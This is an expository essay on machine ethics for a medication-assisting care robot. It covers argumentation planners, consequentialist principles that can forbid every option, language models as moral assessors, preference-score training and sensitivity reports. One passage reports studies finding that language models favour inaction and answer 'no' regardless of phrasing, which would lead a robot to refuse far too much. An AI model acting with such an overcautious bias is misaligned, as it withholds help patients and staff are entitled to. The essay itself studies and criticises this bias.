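The program recommends the book in the first two tests but not in the last two. The second and third tests differ only in how bad it is if others find out. If k measures how bad that is, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05k, which equals 0.3 when k is 4.8. Somebody has to judge whether the other students' anger is more or less than 4.8 times as bad as passing is good.

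With a single numerical theory like this, the procedure always agrees with expected utility. An outcome can defeat another only if its action has the higher expected utility, so nothing can defeat an outcome of the best action. Every worse action has at least one defeated outcome, because the best outcome of the best action is better than the worst outcome of any other. In such cases, retrospection adds an explanation in the form of a complaint and a reply. Kolker and colleagues expect people to find this natural, although their tests involve one scenario and no human judges.

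The procedure can depart from expected utility when it combines theories, as in the last test. Recommending the book is certain to break the ban, so all outcomes of that choice are indefensible, and the amount at stake for the student makes no difference. If the student risked dying rather than failing a test, and every probability stayed the same, the program would still not recommend the book. A designer can avoid this by ranking a human life above data protection, but she has to supply that ordering herself.

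Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method to sequences of actions and let stakeholders rank the theories. In their test, Hal has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. Without it, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten-minute step. His neighbour Carla has some, which he could steal, but without it she has a 10 per cent chance of dying per step. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is

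Σ (probability of a course of events) × (number of successful attacks on it).

| Ranking | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's wellbeing equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, with a ban on stealing of the same rank | Take the insulin | 0.237 |

If Carla comes first, no risk to her is permissible, so Hal waits. With a 40 per cent chance of surviving each step, his chance of surviving all 20 is about one in 90 million. This plan still scores a perfect 0, as does the opposite plan when Hal comes first. When a ranking puts one person strictly first, nobody else's complaint counts. A score of 0 therefore shows that the plan fits the ranking, but not whether the ranking is any good.

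Their explanation of the score also differs slightly from their formula. They describe the score as a sum over the theories of the probability that a plan leads to an outcome the theory condemns. The formula counts every attacking argument, so if a bad outcome has probability 0.1 and three possible outcomes of a rival plan attack it, it adds 0.3 to the score instead of 0.1. Giving the planner more alternatives could therefore raise a plan's score even though the plan is no worse.

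The planner took less than a tenth of a second on this problem, which has 286 combinations of situation and time. But the number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Deciding how to respond to a single refused tablet might be such a problem, provided the robot does not also have to plan the rest of the week.

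### When no option is permissible

Another way to assess a system's ordering is to ask which general properties its verdicts should have. In the 2024 conference paper *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues compared five moral principles on fifteen such properties, including seven from social choice theory, the field of Arrow's theorem. None of the principles has all fifteen properties, and some of the properties are incompatible with each other.

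Two of these properties, consistency preservation and beneficence, can conflict. Consistency preservation requires that if any plan is available, at least one is permissible. Beneficence requires every permissible plan to leave things better than at the start. If a patient will get worse whatever the robot does, consistency preservation requires the robot to have a permissible plan, but beneficence rules out every plan. Only utilitarianism, which permits whatever has the best result, satisfies consistency preservation, and only the principle called "hedonism", which permits any plan that improves on the start, satisfies beneficence.

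Another conflict is between consistency preservation, independence and maximal welfare. Suppose the robot can only ask later, so that by consistency preservation asking later is permissible. After a repair, it can also ask now, which has a better result. Under independence, a plan's status does not depend on the alternatives, so asking later is still permissible. Under maximal welfare, no permissible plan has a worse result than an available one, so asking later is no longer permissible. A designer has to give up at least one of the three properties.

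The other principles in the comparison concern avoiding harm, and each sometimes forbids every plan. In one example, a robot in a burning building can evacuate the staff, put out the fire or call the fire brigade. Evacuating first leads to avoidable damage to the building, and fighting the fire first leads to avoidable injuries. If injury and damage both count as harms and neither has priority, the principle "avoid every avoidable harm" permits no plan. Limarga and colleagues get an answer by putting either safety or property first, so here too someone supplies the ordering.

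The same principle can also make an act permissible because another act has become impossible. Suppose accepting the refusal harms the patient's health, asking again harms her autonomy, and there is no third option. Each harm is avoidable, so the principle forbids both acts. If the robot's loudspeaker then breaks, it can't ask again, so the harm to her health is unavoidable and accepting becomes permissible. Philosophers may see nothing wrong with a principle that allows for dilemmas, but a robot still does something while it waits, so its designer has to decide what it does when both acts are forbidden.

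### Language models as moral assessors

So far, somebody has had to write the rules. Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, seem to remove that need. A nurse can describe the patient in ordinary words and ask what the robot should do. The model's arithmetic is fixed once training ends, but nobody chose it as a logic of harm, and nobody can look up how it combines "severe" with "unlikely".

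Such models can track average human opinion closely. In 2023 Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared ratings of 464 acts from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, where the maximum is 1. But correlation measures only how closely ratings rise and fall together. A model that rated every act exactly twice as bad as people do would have a correlation of 1, and a robot that used those ratings to refuse any act above a certain level would refuse far too much.

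Their verdicts are also sensitive to wording. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the same choice was phrased the opposite way. A robot with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I ask her again?" and to "Should I accept her refusal?" Newer models may be less biased, but a hospital can easily test any model it considers using by asking it both questions.

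Models also disagree with one another. In 2025, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen compared how seven models judged more than 10,000 everyday conflicts from an internet forum whose users vote on who is in the wrong. Each model gave fairly consistent answers when asked repeatedly, but different models often blamed different people. A hospital that replaces one model with another may therefore change how its robot treats patients, even if both models seem sensible and the instructions stay the same.

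Language models can also misinterpret probability words. In 2024 Catarina Belém and her colleagues asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using words such as "likely". Seven gave numbers much like people's, but the models' answers depended more than people's did on whether the speaker's statement was true. If a doctor tells the robot that a relapse is "unlikely", the model's estimate of what the doctor meant may depend partly on what it has learned about relapses.

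### An ordering in the training data

Learning from examples does not remove the need for an ordering. After the first stage of training, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A standard method then gives each answer a score s so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

Further training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer "leave her alone" to "ask again". The difference in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the company hires other raters and 60 per cent of them prefer asking again, the difference is −0.41, and training pushes the model towards asking again, even though nobody has edited a rule about autonomy.

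The scores also don't show how the raters disagree. The difference of 0.41 is the same whether every rater is nearly undecided or 60 per cent are certain of one answer and 40 per cent of the other. Suppose a third of the raters care only about health, a third only about autonomy and a third only about trust, and they rank the robot's three actions as in the circular example of the previous section. Two-thirds of the raters then hold each preference in the circle, but the best-fitting scores are all equal, as they would be if every rater were indifferent between the actions.

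The relocation argument therefore applies to language models too. It is stronger in one respect, because the weight a language model gives to health or autonomy is not written down anywhere, and its developer may not have chosen it deliberately. A reader of *ff4ERA* can at least find the weight of 0.573 for physical harm and object to it.

Defenders can reply that a model learns from far more cases than any expert could put into a table. It may take into account that a patient is fasting, or that she is afraid of her son, even if nobody listed either as an input. This is an advantage over a system with four numerical inputs, and particularists should find it attractive because they doubt that anyone could list every relevant consideration. But taking more considerations into account does not settle whose weights prevail when the raters disagree.

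An outsider can still estimate the weights by experiment. She can describe the same patient many times, raise the chance of a relapse in small steps and record when the advice changes. Suppose a model first recommends asking again at 4 per cent under one wording of the question and at 9 per cent under another. Its advice for patients whose risk lies between those figures then depends on the wording.

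Dyoub and Lisi propose using their fuzzy rules to check a language model's answers and block those that are too risky. People could inspect the rules, but the rules need numbers for severity and mental state, which have to be derived from the conversation. If a second language model derives them and rates the patient's severity at 4 instead of 8, the rules will calculate the risk from the 4.

### What a program can compute and what a person has to choose

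Each of these methods needs people as well as calculation to produce the ordering. The methods differ in which steps people do and which the program does, and a designer can decide this in advance.

| Approach | The program can compute | A named person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valued rules | Which rules apply and what follows from them | The rules, thresholds and priorities |
| Expected harm | The totals, and where the answer changes | The size of each harm, and whether it matters who bears it |
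| Fuzzy rules | The scores, and whether a sicker patient ever scores lower | Membership functions, weights and operations |
| Case-by-case judgment | Similar past cases, and how this one differs | The verdict |
| Language model | A draft answer, and how often rewording changes it | The model, and the tests it has to pass |

The person responsible for a weight should be identified by name, not just as one of "the experts", so that a patient who thinks the robot pressed her too hard can complain to somebody who can change it. A second person should also recompute the results, since a mistake in the weights was enough to reverse part of *ff4ERA*'s ranking.

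Particularists would go further and leave every verdict to a nurse. This is practical if refusals are rare, but a hospital with hundreds a day might let the robot handle the types of case on which its nurses nearly always agree and send the rest to a person. A particularist could accept that as a convenience, as long as the nurse can overrule the robot whenever she notices something its rules leave out.

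The robot should hand over the case when its inputs fall outside the tested range, when no rule applies, or when its principle permits no option. It should also hand over when the best option changes within the range of weights that the responsible person accepts. The options are incomparable in only some of these cases. If a blood test would settle the matter, the robot should request it. If the nurse has the facts and still finds neither option better, even after a small improvement to one of them, "not comparable" describes her view accurately, and scores such as 0.51 and 0.49 would misrepresent it.

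Handing over to the nurse can also cause harm. If the nurse takes forty minutes to arrive, the robot has in effect accepted the refusal for that time. This hardly matters for a vitamin tablet, but for a heart drug it may be the riskiest option. The person responsible for the weights must therefore also choose what the robot does during the wait.

### A sensitivity report

A single score conceals how easily a different input would change the decision. A sensitivity report shows this by giving the values at which the decision changes. In the earlier calculation of expected harm, asking again halved the risks of a mild relapse and a hospital admission but put some pressure on the patient. With the same harms, asking again is better if the harm of the pressure is below half the expected harm of leaving her alone, which is

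0.2 × 10 + q × 100,

where q is the chance of a hospital admission if the robot leaves her alone. Suppose the patient, when she was well, gave answers that put the harm of the pressure between 2.5 and 4.5 on this scale.

| Chance of hospital admission | Ask again if pressure counts as less than | Result for 2.5 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | Leave her alone |
| 5% | 3.5 | Hand over |
| 8% | 5 | Ask again |

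Her exact answer does not matter in the first and last rows, but it does in the middle row. There the robot should hand the decision to the nurse, who can see that the open question is how much the patient minds being asked. If the doctor knows only that the chance is between 2 and 8 per cent, the report should include that range too, because better medical evidence might then settle the decision even if nobody has agreed on the weight.

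The report should state who provided each weight, when, and what question they were answering. Where the people affected disagree, it should give a separate result for each of them instead of an average, as fEDM+ does with its three scores. It should also show whether a fuzzy system's decision stays the same when the scale or defuzzification method changes, and whether a language model's decision stays the same when the question is reworded.

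Changing the inputs one at a time is not enough, because a decision may survive a slightly higher weight for pressure and a slightly lower chance of admission separately, but not together. With a 5 per cent chance and a weight of 3, the robot asks again. It still does if only the weight rises, to 3.4, or if only the chance falls, to 4.2 per cent. But the lower chance reduces the limit on the weight to 3.1, so if both change, the robot leaves her alone.

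A sensitivity report can vary only the inputs that the system has. The first version of the model in fEDM+ had no input for long-term consequences, so varying the weights would not have shown that those consequences mattered. Similarly, if the patient refuses her noon dose because she is fasting, the table above will not show her reason. The robot should pass on her own words along with the numbers.
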